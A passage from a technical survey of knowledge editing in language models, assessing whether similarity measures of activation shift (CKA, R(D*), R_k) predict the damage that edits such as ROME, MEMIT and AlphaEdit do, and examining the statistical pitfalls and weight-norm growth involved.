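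They then computed the rank correlation between each measure and the difference in behaviour. A correlation of 1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order.

| What varied between the BERT models | Behaviour measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Training seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
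| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

The third row is closest to model editing because all 100 models started from the same pretrained weights. The correlations in that row are moderate, and those in the last two rows are weak for every measure. The high correlations in the first two rows come from drastic changes, such as switching to a different layer or deleting most of the components.

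CKA's insensitivity has a mathematical explanation. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that the effect on CKA of disturbing a component grows with the square of that component's variance, so the largest components dominate the score. CKA also responds weakly to small changes in general because, as *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) proves, their first-order effects cancel, leaving only second-order ones. On a single axis, for example, random noise a tenth as large as the original spread would lower CKA only to about 0.99.

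In the made-up dataset from the sections on plots, suppose an edit moves half the points by +5 along the third coordinate and the other half by −5. Every point has moved by 50 times the original spread along that coordinate, but CKA is still 0.97.

CKA can be too high for another reason. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the standard formula tends towards 1 when there are many more dimensions than samples, even for unrelated data. With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, two sets of random noise would score about 0.8. The bias should be smaller for real activations, which vary less evenly across dimensions. A debiased formula is also available. CKA can also be too low. The same paper notes that Davari and colleagues could change CKA as much as they liked by moving a subset of the points, without affecting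 the network's behaviour.

### Newer benchmarks

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) compared 24 similarity measures in *ReSi*, using six tests on language, vision and graph models. No measure did well everywhere. CKA, for example, ranked first for language models but eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. For language models, they recommend CKA or distance correlation. Like R(D*), distance correlation compares two tables of pairwise distances, but it ignores their overall scale.

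The ranking gives little information about how closely a measure tracks performance. For BERT models trained on film reviews, CKA had a correlation of −0.06 with the difference in accuracy between two models, and no measure exceeded 0.35. Correlations with how much the models' individual predictions differed were higher, at 0.48 for CKA and 0.56 for the best measure. Two models can have the same accuracy while making different mistakes, and the activations seem to reflect the specific mistakes better than the number of mistakes. A study of editing damage should therefore count the individual answers that changed as well as compare benchmark scores.

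The results also depended on how the data was prepared. Two versions of the Procrustes measure differ only in whether they first rescale the activations to a standard overall size. In a test of whether measures could separate BERT models trained on different amounts of randomly labelled data, the version that kept the original size scored 0.86, while the version that rescaled scored 0.49.

In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) modified CKA and distance correlation to compare the arrangement of points at several scales, or across several layers at once. Their versions scored higher than all earlier measures in several settings on ReSi and on a test from Ding and colleagues' benchmark.

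This evidence applies only partly to editing. The benchmarks mostly compare models that differ in training seed or data, and ReSi uses only the last layer. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Klabunde and colleagues included plain paired displacement. That measure makes little sense for networks with unrelated coordinates, but it is the natural choice for comparing an edited model with its original.

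One result does favour stricter measures. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) tested how well different measures distinguish families of models. Among measures that first map one model's activations onto the other's, those that allowed more flexible mappings performed worse. Paired displacement allows no mapping, so extrapolating this trend would support it, but the study did not test it on edited models.

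### Moving as a block or rearranging

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, April 2026) used two measures together to find out what kind of shift accompanies forgetting. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 10,000 invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers then tested real facts that the model could state correctly before fine-tuning and that were not in the training data.

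They measured drift as the average cosine distance between each real place's activation before and after training, at the middle layer. They also measured how much the places had rearranged among themselves, using the average change in cosine similarity between pairs:

average |cos(h′ᵢ, h′ⱼ) − cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)|

In a third condition, self-distillation, they trained the model on realistic names but penalised changes in its output probabilities relative to an earlier checkpoint.

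| Training | Drift | Change between pairs | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic names | About 11% | About 0.07 | 10.3 points |
| Realistic names, self-distillation | About 5% | About 0.02 | About 3 points |
| Random identifiers | About 5% | Not reported | 2.1 points |

All three runs drifted by about 5% within the first pass through the data. Kaplan and colleagues attribute this drift to learning the question format, which did little harm. On that reading, only the further rise to 11% is linked to forgetting, so a study that reported the total drift without a control run would have counted a mostly harmless change as part of the damage.

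They also conclude that the real places rearranged among themselves as well as moving together. The figures don't quite establish this, because adding the same vector to every activation also changes the cosines between them. For example, training might have added one common vector at right angles to all the activations. If the activations had equal lengths and an average pairwise cosine of 0.66, a drift of 11% would then raise that average by 0.07, which matches the reported change. R(D*) would be zero in that case, because a common movement leaves every distance the same, so calculating it would help settle the question.

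Fine-tuning also changes far more weights than ROME or MEMIT, so edited models may not drift by the same amount. The same design would still work for editing, however. Edits about invented subjects with random names could show how much of a shift comes from editing in general and how much from overlap with real subjects.

### A small set of measures

Four measures together cover most of the possible changes, though no single number covers them all. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) takes a similar approach, reporting paired distance, cosine similarity and CKA at every layer to compare language models trained by different methods.

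1. **Paired displacement, split into common and individual movement.** Let δᵢ = h′ᵢ − hᵢ, and let δ̄ be the average of these vectors. Then (1/n) Σ‖δᵢ‖² = ‖δ̄‖² + (1/n) Σ‖δᵢ − δ̄‖². The first term on the right is the squared centroid distance, and the second is everything it misses. In the three-point example, adding 10 gives 100 + 0 and the swap gives 0 + 6. This measure respects the fact that the later layers still read the original coordinates.
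2. **Cosine distance, with and without the largest coordinates.** It shows how much of the movement would remain after normalization removes each vector's length, and whether one or two coordinates determine the result.
3. **R(D*), with the ratio ‖D*‖ / ‖D₀‖.** R(D*) detects rearrangement without being affected by a common movement. The ratio helps to tell rearrangement from stretching, since it is 2 when all distances double and 1 for the swap.
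4. **The median Rₖ.** It can reveal changes in low-variance directions that hardly affect the other three. The median should leave out directions whose usual size is below the noise floor from the second recording of the unedited model.

CKA, preferably debiased, is worth adding for comparison with other papers. A classifier tested on new prompts is useful for checking whether activations differ at all before and after editing, but not for ranking editing methods whose shifts it detects perfectly.

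Researchers should choose one of these as the main measure before looking at the model's performance. Four measures at three layers and two token positions give 24 numbers for each edited model. Even if none of them were related to damage, on average about one would correlate with it at the usual 5% significance level.

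## Testing whether a larger shift goes with more damage

Testing claim (b), that the size of the shift predicts the damage, requires measuring both in many edited models. Two studies come closest to this. Nishi and colleagues edited a small transformer they had trained themselves, and Ren and colleagues followed full-size language models through long sequences of edits.

### One edit to a small transformer

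Nishi and colleagues wanted a model whose knowledge had a known structure, so they invented 2,048 entities and arranged them in three rings, each with its own random order. Each ring has eight relations, which link an entity to its neighbours one to four places away in either direction. They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks along these relations, so it learned to name the next entity when given an entity and a relation.

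The model recalled between 93.7% and 99.4% of the facts, depending on the ring. It also correctly answered 79% to 94% of questions that combined two relations in ways it had not seen in training, which suggests that it had learned the rings rather than just a list of facts. Its activations also formed a ring at the output of the second attention layer.

The researchers then used ROME to insert one false fact at a time, replacing the correct answer with an entity one to four places away from it. They made 25 edits at each distance. One ring contained the edited fact, another supplied facts that the edit was meant to preserve, and the remaining ring was not used in the editing. The researchers rotated these roles among the rings. The table gives the average loss in recall, in percentage points, and the average R(D\*), which measures how much the distances between entities changed.

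| Distance of new answer from old | Loss, edited ring | Loss, protected ring | Loss, unused ring | R(D\*), edited ring | R(D\*), protected ring | R(D\*), unused ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.49 | 1.91 | 1.75 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 67.01 | 66.70 | 67.00 | 21.93 | 20.84 | 21.89 |
| 3 | 77.07 | 75.49 | 76.12 | 26.22 | 25.32 | 26.52 |
| 4 | 77.94 | 75.42 | 77.90 | 27.90 | 27.28 | 28.68 |

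At distances of two or more, a single edit destroyed most of the small model's knowledge, even in the unused ring. ROME does far less harm to real language models. One edit to GPT-2 XL lowered its score on neighbourhood prompts by less than three points. The small model's activations have only 24 numbers each, so thousands of facts must share a few directions, which probably makes it unusually fragile.

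Shift and damage both jump between distances 1 and 2, but they track each other less closely at larger distances. From distance 3 to 4, R(D\*) on the unused ring rises by 8% while accuracy falls by less than two points. Accuracy could have fallen further, since the model was getting about 19% of the facts in that ring right. On the protected ring, the shift grows but the loss hardly changes.

The tables give no unit for R(D\*), so the size of the shift is hard to interpret. If the values are plain ratios, as the formula implies, a value of 28 means that the distances between entities grew about 28-fold. Rearranging the entities without enlarging the whole set can't raise R(D\*) above √2 (about 1.41), so the measure would mostly reflect how far the ring had expanded rather than how badly the edit had scrambled it. If the values are percentages, the distances changed by between 1.8% and 28.7%,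 which would fit better with the tiny loss at distance 1. The ranking of the edits is the same either way.

Nishi and colleagues also used ROME to correct facts the model had learned wrongly. These edits lowered recall by an average of about 22 points on every ring. Across the corrected models, a linear fit on R(D\*) accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy loss (r² = 0.905).

This correlation is the best evidence for claim (b) in either study. Each model received exactly one edit, so the number of edits can't explain it. Another difference between the edits, such as the size of the weight change, could still explain it.

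### Plots that depend on the model's answers

The published Isomap plots show a neat ring breaking up as accuracy falls, but they are not independent evidence, because the researchers used the edited model's answers to produce them. In the raw plots, the projection squashes the ring so that different segments overlap. To make the shape clearer, the researchers asked the unedited model for the edited entity's neighbours, then asked the edited model a question about each one. They restricted Isomap's table of distances to the entities that the edited model gave as answers.

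When an edited model answers wrongly, it changes which entities enter the plot, so the ring could look broken even if no activation had moved. Nishi and colleagues defend the procedure on the grounds that it uses only the model's predictions, not the true order of the ring. This keeps the correct answers from affecting the plot, but it makes the plot depend on the model's behaviour. They also publish the raw plots, which show the points flattening and clustering after larger edits. R(D\*) avoids the problem because it is calculated from distances in the full activation space, not from the plot.

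### What varying the distance can show

Nishi and colleagues argue that choosing the distance of the false answer "approximates an intervention on representation geometry itself" and offers compelling evidence that shattering causes the loss of performance, rather than only correlating with it, though they "do not claim formal proof".

The qualification matters because they varied the distance between the old and new answers, and the geometry changed as a result. A more distant answer might enlarge the shift and increase the damage by separate routes. Their data could partly address this. For example, a correlation between R(D\*) and lost accuracy among the 25 edits at distance 2 could not be due to differences in distance. The averages in the table can't show whether such a correlation exists.

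### Months and cities in pretrained models

To see whether the pattern extends to a real language model, Nishi and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B Instruct's knowledge of the calendar. For example, the correct answer to the prompt "January is followed eight months later by the month of" is "September". They moved the answer one, two or three months earlier, to August, July or June. Twelve starting months and three intervals (eight, nine and ten months) gave 36 edits for each distance. They applied the edits with MEMIT in batches of four, keeping the order the same.

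The shift among the twelve months was measured at layer 19, the earliest layer where the months formed a clear ring. Damage was measured with MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, which the model answered after reasoning step by step. As the distance grew from one month to three, the ring became more distorted and the benchmark score gradually fell.

All three models had 36 edits, so edit count can't explain the difference between them. But with only three models, the scores would fall in this order one time in six even if they were unrelated to the shift. The shift was also measured on the months, whose activations the edits were supposed to change, while the damage was measured on unrelated exam questions. Recording activations on those questions would show whether they shifted too.

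The remaining experiments measured the shift but not the damage. In Mamba-2.8B, a language model with a different architecture, the months also became more distorted at larger edit distances, but the researchers could not run the benchmark because the model had not been trained to follow instructions. In GPT-2 XL, they used ROME to change the country the model assigned to each of 25 European cities. Reassigning a city to the country farthest away in the model's activations produced an R(D\*) about 15% larger, on average, than reassigning it to the closest one. These results support a link between edit distance and shift, but they do not test claim (b).

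### Correlating R_k with performance

Ren and colleagues tested the link over long sequences of edits. Their measure, R_k, divides the change along each direction by that direction's usual size. At each checkpoint, they took the median R_k in every edited layer and averaged the medians. They then compared this number with four scores:

- Reliability is accuracy on the edited facts.
- Generalisation is accuracy on paraphrases of them.
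- Portability is accuracy on questions that require reasoning from an edited fact.
- Locality is accuracy on unrelated questions.

The table gives Spearman's rank correlations between R_k and the score, with p-values in brackets. A correlation of −1 means that the score falls every time R_k rises. WISE is an editor that stores new facts in extra weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

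| Score | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | −0.86 (0.003) | −0.96 (<0.001) | −0.20 (0.60) | −0.77 (0.016) |
| Generalisation | −0.86 (0.003) | −0.42 (0.26) | 0.64 (0.07) | −0.08 (0.83) |
| Portability | −0.86 (0.003) | −0.81 (0.008) | 0.35 (0.36) | −0.66 (0.051) |
| Locality | −0.91 (<0.001) | −0.73 (0.026) | 0.03 (0.93) | −0.49 (0.19) |

All four correlations are strong for ROME and three are strong for MEMIT, but none is significant for AlphaEdit. Ren and colleagues suggest that this may be because AlphaEdit restricts its weight changes. They left out MEND because its scores dropped to zero too quickly to correlate with anything.

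Only locality measures damage, because the other three scores depend on the edited facts. Its correlation with R_k is significant for ROME and MEMIT but not for AlphaEdit or WISE.

Ren and colleagues don't state how many checkpoints they used, but the p-values fit nine. For example, a correlation of −0.7289 has a p-value of 0.0259 only with nine points. The checkpoints were probably at 1, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 edits and at the end of the dataset, since the study reports scores at these points. With nine points, a correlation, positive or negative, has to be stronger than about 0.67 to be significant, so the AlphaEdit results can't rule out a moderate relation.

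The nine checkpoints behind ROME's locality figure may also contain little information. The unrounded value, −0.9129, is exactly the value produced if five of the nine scores tie at zero and the other four fall in perfect order as R_k rises. If so, more than half of the points come from a model that had already lost every unrelated fact in the test.

The appendix repeats the analysis with other summaries of R_k, such as its 90th percentile in each layer, and other ways of combining the layers, for twelve versions in all. ROME's correlations stay between −0.85 and −0.91. MEMIT's correlation with locality ranges from −0.71 to −0.97, and its correlation with generalisation is never significant. For AlphaEdit, two versions give a significant positive correlation with generalisation (0.78 and 0.77), meaning the model handled paraphrases better when the shift was larger.

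The results for ROME and MEMIT therefore don't depend on one choice of summary. But all twelve versions use the same checkpoints, and several produce identical numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among twelve independent tests would be.

### Two steady trends always correlate

If the shift and the damage both grow steadily over a sequence of edits, they will correlate perfectly even if they are otherwise unrelated. Significance tests don't detect this problem.

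Suppose each batch of edits moves the activations a long way in directions that the later layers ignore and a tiny distance in a direction that they use, and that the tiny movement causes all the damage. The table shows nine made-up checkpoints from such a model.

| Edits | Shift | Accuracy (%) | Shift added since last checkpoint | Accuracy lost since last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 70 | – | – |
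| 200 | 2.2 | 69 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 300 | 3.0 | 68 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 400 | 4.2 | 66 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 500 | 5.0 | 64 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 600 | 6.2 | 63 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 700 | 7.0 | 62 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 800 | 8.2 | 60 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 900 | 9.0 | 58 | 0.8 | 2 |

Spearman's correlation between shift and accuracy is −1, and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is −0.99. Each checkpoint contains all the edits of the one before, so the nine accuracy scores were not equally likely to come in any order. If they had been, a perfect ranking in either direction would occur about once in 181,000 tries, but that probability doesn't apply here. Any measure that rises at every checkpoint, such as the computer's running time, would have the same Spearman correlation with accuracy.

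In the last two columns, the correlation disappears. The batches that added 1.2 to the shift lowered accuracy by 1, 2, 1 and 2 points, and so did the batches that added 0.8. If the shift had caused the damage, the batches that added more to it should have lowered accuracy more.

The published scores allow a similar check on the real study. Ren and colleagues list Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores at eight edit counts. These are probably the same checkpoints, without the one at 100 edits. The "edit count" columns show the scores' rank correlations with the edit count instead of with R_k.

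| Editor | Reliability and R_k | Reliability and edit count | Locality and R_k | Locality and edit count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −0.86 | −0.91 | −0.91 | −0.87 |
| MEMIT | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.73 | −0.52 |
| AlphaEdit | −0.20 | −0.68 | 0.03 | −0.80 |

For ROME, the number of edits predicts performance about as well as the measured activations do. MEMIT's locality follows R_k more closely than it follows the edit count, so R_k may carry some information beyond the edit count. However, one checkpoint is missing and the scores are rounded to two decimal places.

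The AlphaEdit row is more surprising. AlphaEdit does a small amount of damage, with locality falling from 0.13 to 0.08 as edits accumulate, but this measure of the shift, R_k, doesn't track the decline at all.

### A possible recording problem

A mismatch between recordings may explain this result. After a single edit to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average R_k at layer 5 was 339 under each of AlphaEdit, MEMIT and ROME. The activation changes in Llama-2-13B were also nearly identical, which suggested a similar mismatch.

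Another of the study's tables suggests that something besides the edits differed between the recordings. It shows how well the 2,000 main directions of variation at layer 30 still aligned with the original ones over AlphaEdit's first ten edits. The alignment was 0.003 after one edit, 0.940 after two, 0.936 after three and 0.002 after four, and it kept switching between high and low up to the tenth. One edit is unlikely to scramble these directions and the next to restore them. ROME makes different changes, but its alignment was also near zero after 1, 4, 6, 8 and 10 edits and higher after 2, 3, 5 and 9.

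A recording error of fixed size would matter most for AlphaEdit, whose real shift is small, and least for ROME and MEMIT after they had ruined the model. It could produce strong correlations for ROME and MEMIT and none for AlphaEdit, even if shift relates to damage in the same way for all three. Measuring the noise floor would show whether the error is large enough to do this.

### Separating the shift from the edit count

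A partial correlation cannot adjust for edit count in the made-up example, because the shift and the edit count rank the checkpoints identically. Removing the edit count leaves no variation in the shift's ranking to correlate with damage. Studies need data in which the shift and the edit count can vary separately.

**Step-to-step changes.** Correlating the change in shift with the change in accuracy between neighbouring checkpoints removes a steady trend, as in the last two columns of the example. The checkpoints should be equally spaced. Otherwise, the step from 500 to 1,000 edits will tend to show larger changes in both than the step from 10 to 20, simply because it contains more edits.

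The drawback is that the accuracy estimates are noisy. On 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is as large as the drops in the example. Asking the same questions every time helps, because much of the error then cancels when accuracies are compared.

Reversals are especially informative because a steady trend can't produce them. In Llama-2-13B, Ren and colleagues found that the alignment of the ten main directions under ROME was 0.999 after seven edits, 0.008 after eight, 0.004 after nine and 0.992 after ten. If the model's accuracy also collapsed at the eighth edit and returned at the tenth, the link between alignment and performance would be hard to dismiss. If accuracy stayed the same, the measure or the recording would be at fault. The question is open because this model was scored only after single edits and after the full sequence.

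A researcher can make many copies of the model, give each a different set of edits of the same size, and check whether the copies with larger shifts have more damage. With 30 copies, a correlation above about 0.36 is statistically significant. For their scores at ten edits, Ren and colleagues divided 100 facts into ten groups and edited a fresh copy of the model with each group. They averaged the results, but the ten separate pairs of shift and locality scores would have provided a test unaffected by trends across edit counts.

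The facts edited into each copy should come from the same dataset and be similarly difficult. If one copy happens to get more facts about the same subject, its edits may interfere with each other more, which could increase both the shift and the damage.

**Prompt-level analysis.** A single edited model can also provide a thousand data points. For each held-out question that the model answered correctly before editing, the researcher records how far the activation moved and whether the answer is still right. All the questions are put to the same edited model, so edit count is constant. The plot by Yang and colleagues already has part of this design, with a separate point for each edit, but both axes show movement. Replacing one axis with the change in the model's answers would make the plot a test of claim (b).

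A simple summary is the probability that the representation of a randomly chosen lost question shifted farther than that of a randomly chosen retained one. If the model lost 200 answers and kept 800, there are 160,000 pairs of one lost and one retained question. If the lost question's representation shifted farther in 120,000 of them, the probability is 0.75, where 0.5 would mean no relation.

Editing can more easily make the model answer a question wrong if the right answer had only a narrow lead beforehand, so the analysis should compare questions with similar original leads. It should also treat questions about the same subject as a group, because their activations tend to move together.

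The main R_k table contains 16 correlations, eight of which are significant at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction divides that threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.003. Five correlations remain significant, namely all four for ROME and the one with reliability for MEMIT. MEMIT's correlation with locality is no longer significant, even if the correction covers only the four locality tests and the threshold is 0.0125.

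The correction guards against chance findings among many tests, but not against correlations produced by shared trends. The correlation in the made-up example would still be significant after a correction for thousands of tests.

### Thresholds and narrow ranges

Real declines are often less steady than the one in the made-up example. Under MEMIT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's reliability stayed between 0.71 and 0.79 up to 500 edits but was zero at 1,000. ROME's collapse between 10 and 50 edits was similarly abrupt. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) describes a similar threshold over 20 rounds of editing, with general ability stable at first, declining rapidly after round 10 and then almost disappearing.

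Spearman's correlation handles such data badly because it ranks the scores and ignores the size of the gaps between them. MEMIT's drop from 0.74 to 0.73, which may be noise, counts for about as much as the drop from 0.71 to zero. A strong correlation can therefore result from one large drop and a chance ordering of the remaining scores.

The spectral study's measure, which compares the main directions of the edited weight matrix with those of the original and doesn't use activations, also declined along with performance. Almost any measure of what the edits changed is likely to look different once a model collapses, so a match with performance at that point is weak support for any particular measure.

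One extreme group can also determine the result of an ordinary correlation. For MEMIT in the ring experiment, the average R(D\*) and the average loss on the unused ring have an r² of 0.95 across the four distances. Without distance 1, where the model was almost intact, r² falls to 0.16. Three points are too few to rule out a relation among the damaged models, but the high r² mainly reflects the difference between one almost intact model and three damaged ones. The r² of 0.905 for the corrective edits would be more convincing if it held separately among the mildly damaged models and among the badly damaged ones.

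The range can also be too narrow. AlphaEdit's reliability fell only from 0.83 to 0.69, so random variation between checkpoints could easily hide a real relation. Longer runs would help, because Suresh and Hariharan saw AlphaEdit's benchmark scores begin to decline at about 5,000 edits.

The most useful checkpoints are those around the threshold. If the shift grows sharply at 600 edits and performance collapses at 700, the shift at least comes early enough to be a cause and could serve as a warning. If performance falls first, the large shift that follows can't explain the start of the decline.

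### Comparing different editors

Papers that propose an editor usually argue that it does less damage than other methods because it causes less shift. But shift and damage can be related within one editor's runs without being related across editors. Nishi and colleagues repeated the ring experiment with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, a relative of MEMIT. The table gives R(D\*) followed by the loss of recall on the unused ring.

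| Editor | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 21.89; 67.00 | 26.52; 76.12 | 28.68; 77.90 |
| MEMIT | 7.49; 51.85 | 8.35; 63.96 | 7.70; 70.26 |
| AlphaEdit | 6.89; 47.53 | 7.60; 59.57 | 6.99; 66.09 |
| PMET | 6.14; 43.40 | 5.75; 44.29 | 6.31; 52.67 |

At every distance, the editors rank in the same order on both measures, with ROME the worst and PMET the best. Two unrelated rankings of four editors would match one time in 24, so this is modest evidence for claim (b) between methods. The three distances don't count as three separate tests, because each editor probably behaves similarly at all of them.

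However, edits with similar shifts can do different amounts of damage. AlphaEdit has almost the same R(D\*) at distances 2 and 4, but the loss is 19 points larger at distance 4. ROME at distance 2 does about as much damage as AlphaEdit at distance 4, with three times the shift. For MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the shift on the unused ring shrinks from distance 3 to distance 4 while the damage grows. Nishi and colleagues write that greater distance goes with greater shattering for all the methods, but this is true only of the jump from distance 1.

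In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whether a larger shift goes with more damage depends on how much of the activation space the measure covers. The alignment of the ten main directions was nearly the same after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits (0.973) as after ten ROME edits (0.971), and so was reliability (0.74 and 0.73). For the 200 main directions, alignment was much lower under AlphaEdit (0.128) than under ROME (0.412), which means a larger shift. Yet the AlphaEdit model kept more of its unrelated knowledge, with a locality of 0.10 against 0.06.

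Editors with similar shifts can also perform differently. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026), which introduced the editor M-ORE for models that process images and text, plots activations on unrelated inputs after 100 and 500 edits. AlphaEdit's activations were about as stable as M-ORE's, but M-ORE performed better over long sequences of edits. This is only a mild counterexample, because performance depends partly on how well the edits succeed, which can differ between editors that do equally little damage. A difference in shift also may not be visible in the plots.

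Comparisons of two editors provide even less evidence, because the editor with the smaller shift will also have the better scores half the time by chance. For example, Cao and colleagues found that the F1 score for recognising paraphrases never moved by more than 0.054 under DeltaEdit, which also had the smaller shift.

A proper test would apply perhaps ten editors to the same model and the same facts, and match them on how many edits succeed. An editor that changes nothing causes no shift and no damage, so including weak editors could create a correlation that wouldn't show how to edit well. Most editors have a setting that trades success against preservation, such as the constant that multiplies C₀ in MEMIT. Researchers could adjust it until every editor reached, say, 90% efficacy, and then compare shift with damage.

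## Other explanations that fit the same evidence

Even if a study matched its editing methods on edit success and found that larger shifts went with more damage, the shift could be a by-product of another effect that causes the damage. Sequential editing enlarges the edited matrices, changes their main directions and makes the model assign unusually high probabilities to the new facts, and all of these effects tend to grow with the number of edits. Each would also produce a shift, since a weight edit can only affect the output through the hidden representations. These effects are worth separating because each leads to a prediction that the size of the shift alone does not.

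### Growing weight norms

While developing their editor ENCORE, Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B in batches of 100 and tracked the Frobenius norms of the edited matrices in layers 4 to 8. The norms grew to more than ten times their original size under MEMIT and about twice under AlphaEdit, and they never fell between updates. Tenfold growth means the accumulated changes are at least nine times as large as the original matrix.

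Some growth is almost inevitable. When an editor adds Δ to W,

‖W + Δ‖² = ‖W‖² + 2⟨W, Δ⟩ + ‖Δ‖²

where ⟨W, Δ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. This term is close to zero unless the change happens to line up with the existing weights, so the norm usually rises. Over a sequence of edits, norm growth therefore has the same problem as shift size, because it would correlate with any steady decline.

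The proposed mechanism depends on how the layers' outputs combine. The output layer receives the sum of what every block has added, normalized to a fixed length. Suppose the edited layer adds (0, 1) and all the others together add (10, 0). After the sum is rescaled to length 1, the other layers contribute 0.995. If the edited layer adds (0, 10) instead, their contribution falls to 0.707. Changing the edited layer's output from (0, 1) to (0, 3) or to (0, −1) moves the sum by 2 either way, but the other layers' contribution falls to 0.958 in the first case and stays at 0.995 in the second. Under this account, damage depends on how far the edited layers outweigh the rest of the network, and not only on how far the activations move.

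Gupta and colleagues measured this on Wikipedia text by adding up the lengths of all the blocks' outputs and calculating each block's share. Layer 8 had about 1% of the total before editing, 7% after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits and almost 40% after 10,000 MEMIT edits. Under MEMIT, the five edited layers together had 85%. The researchers call this "importance hacking", meaning that the edits succeed partly because the edited layers override the others, which harms general abilities that depend on those other layers.

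The increase in the matrix norm alone doesn't explain the AlphaEdit figures. Doubling the matrix evenly would make its outputs about twice as long, which is too little to raise the share from 1% to 7%. Either the growth is concentrated in directions that ordinary keys use, or the other layers contribute less than before.

### What ENCORE's remedies fixed

ENCORE makes two changes to MEMIT. One adds a penalty on the size of the weight change, λₙ‖W′ − W‖², which gives the update

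Δ = RK₁ᵀ(λₚK₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹

Here λₚK₀K₀ᵀ has the same role as C₀ in MEMIT, and a larger λₙ gives a smaller update. The other change stops the search for a target value early, once the new answer is the most probable next token in every context used for the search. The table shows the results for Llama3-8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits. Lower generation entropy means more repetitive text.

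| Editor | Efficacy | Specificity | Generation entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.68 | 51.31 | 373 |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.78 | 50.25 | 561 |
| MEMIT with norm penalty | 85.72 | 58.45 | 367 |
| ENCORE (both) | 88.77 | 60.07 | 524 |

ENCORE also kept the model's average score on six benchmark tasks close to the original throughout. But with the norm penalty alone, the generated text was as repetitive as under MEMIT. Early stopping fixed most of the repetition, so the two remedies seem to address different problems.

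Specificity, or accuracy on neighbouring facts, is a weak point. An unedited Llama3-8B scores about 90% on it, so the edited model had lost much of this accuracy even though its benchmark scores had not dropped. Controlling norm growth may protect general abilities without solving the interference between similar subjects.

The penalty's success is also weaker evidence for the norm account than it seems, because limiting the whole weight change should reduce the shift and the interference between edits as well. Gupta and colleagues report that the penalty helped much less with AlphaEdit and with EMMET, a version of ROME that edits in batches. This is unsurprising for AlphaEdit, whose norms had grown far less to begin with.

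### Where activation norms fall

Longer outputs from the edited layers don't necessarily make the hidden representations longer. In a companion study, *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through GPT2-XL and GPT-J before and after editing. In GPT2-XL, where ROME edits layer 17, the hidden representations kept their length up to that layer and then became shorter than in the original model. After 2,000 edits, their length at layer 40 was almost half the original.

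One of the two studies compared the lengths of the blocks' separate outputs, and the other measured the length of their sum. If the running sum is (10, 0) and an edited layer adds (−4, 0) instead of (1, 0), its output is four times as long, but the total shrinks from 11 to 6. The edited layers' share rises further if later layers produce shorter vectors. Gupta and colleagues write in the companion study that, in the ENCORE experiments, the vectors from the edited matrices grew longer and those from the later layers became shorter.

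Whatever the cause, average activation length is a poor measure of the shift. It can fall as the damage grows, and it could stay the same if one effect cancelled the other.

The companion study also tested whether the activations had changed direction. Gupta and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell which of two layers an activation in the unedited model came from, with close to 100% accuracy. When they applied the same classifiers to the edited model, accuracy began to fall immediately after the edited layer, and after 2,000 edits the classifiers mislabeled many activations.

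This is good evidence that the activations shifted, but not that their direction changed. Suppose activations at two layers point the same way and have lengths of about 1 and 4, with the classifier's boundary at 2.5. Halving the longer ones puts them on the wrong side of the boundary without changing their direction. Rescaling each edited activation to its original length before classifying it would remove this ambiguity.

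Norm growth also occurs without damage. The norms of Llama-2-7B's matrices rose during ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA fine-tuning and further pretraining on Python code. The researchers suggest that this growth is harmless because all the matrices grow together. If they are right, the relevant measure is the imbalance in norms between edited and unedited layers.

### Overfitting to the edited facts

The search for a target value can continue long after the new answer is already the model's most probable answer. Gupta and colleagues measured the effect on 1,000 facts. The unedited Llama3-8B gave correct facts an average probability of 0.49. The table shows the probability of edited facts, with and without early stopping, and specificity after 10,000 sequential edits.

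| Editor | Probability | With early stopping | Specificity | With early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMET | 0.99 | 0.61 | 49.08 | 55.74 |
| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.41 | 51.31 | 50.25 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.75 | 0.33 | 52.90 | 56.50 |

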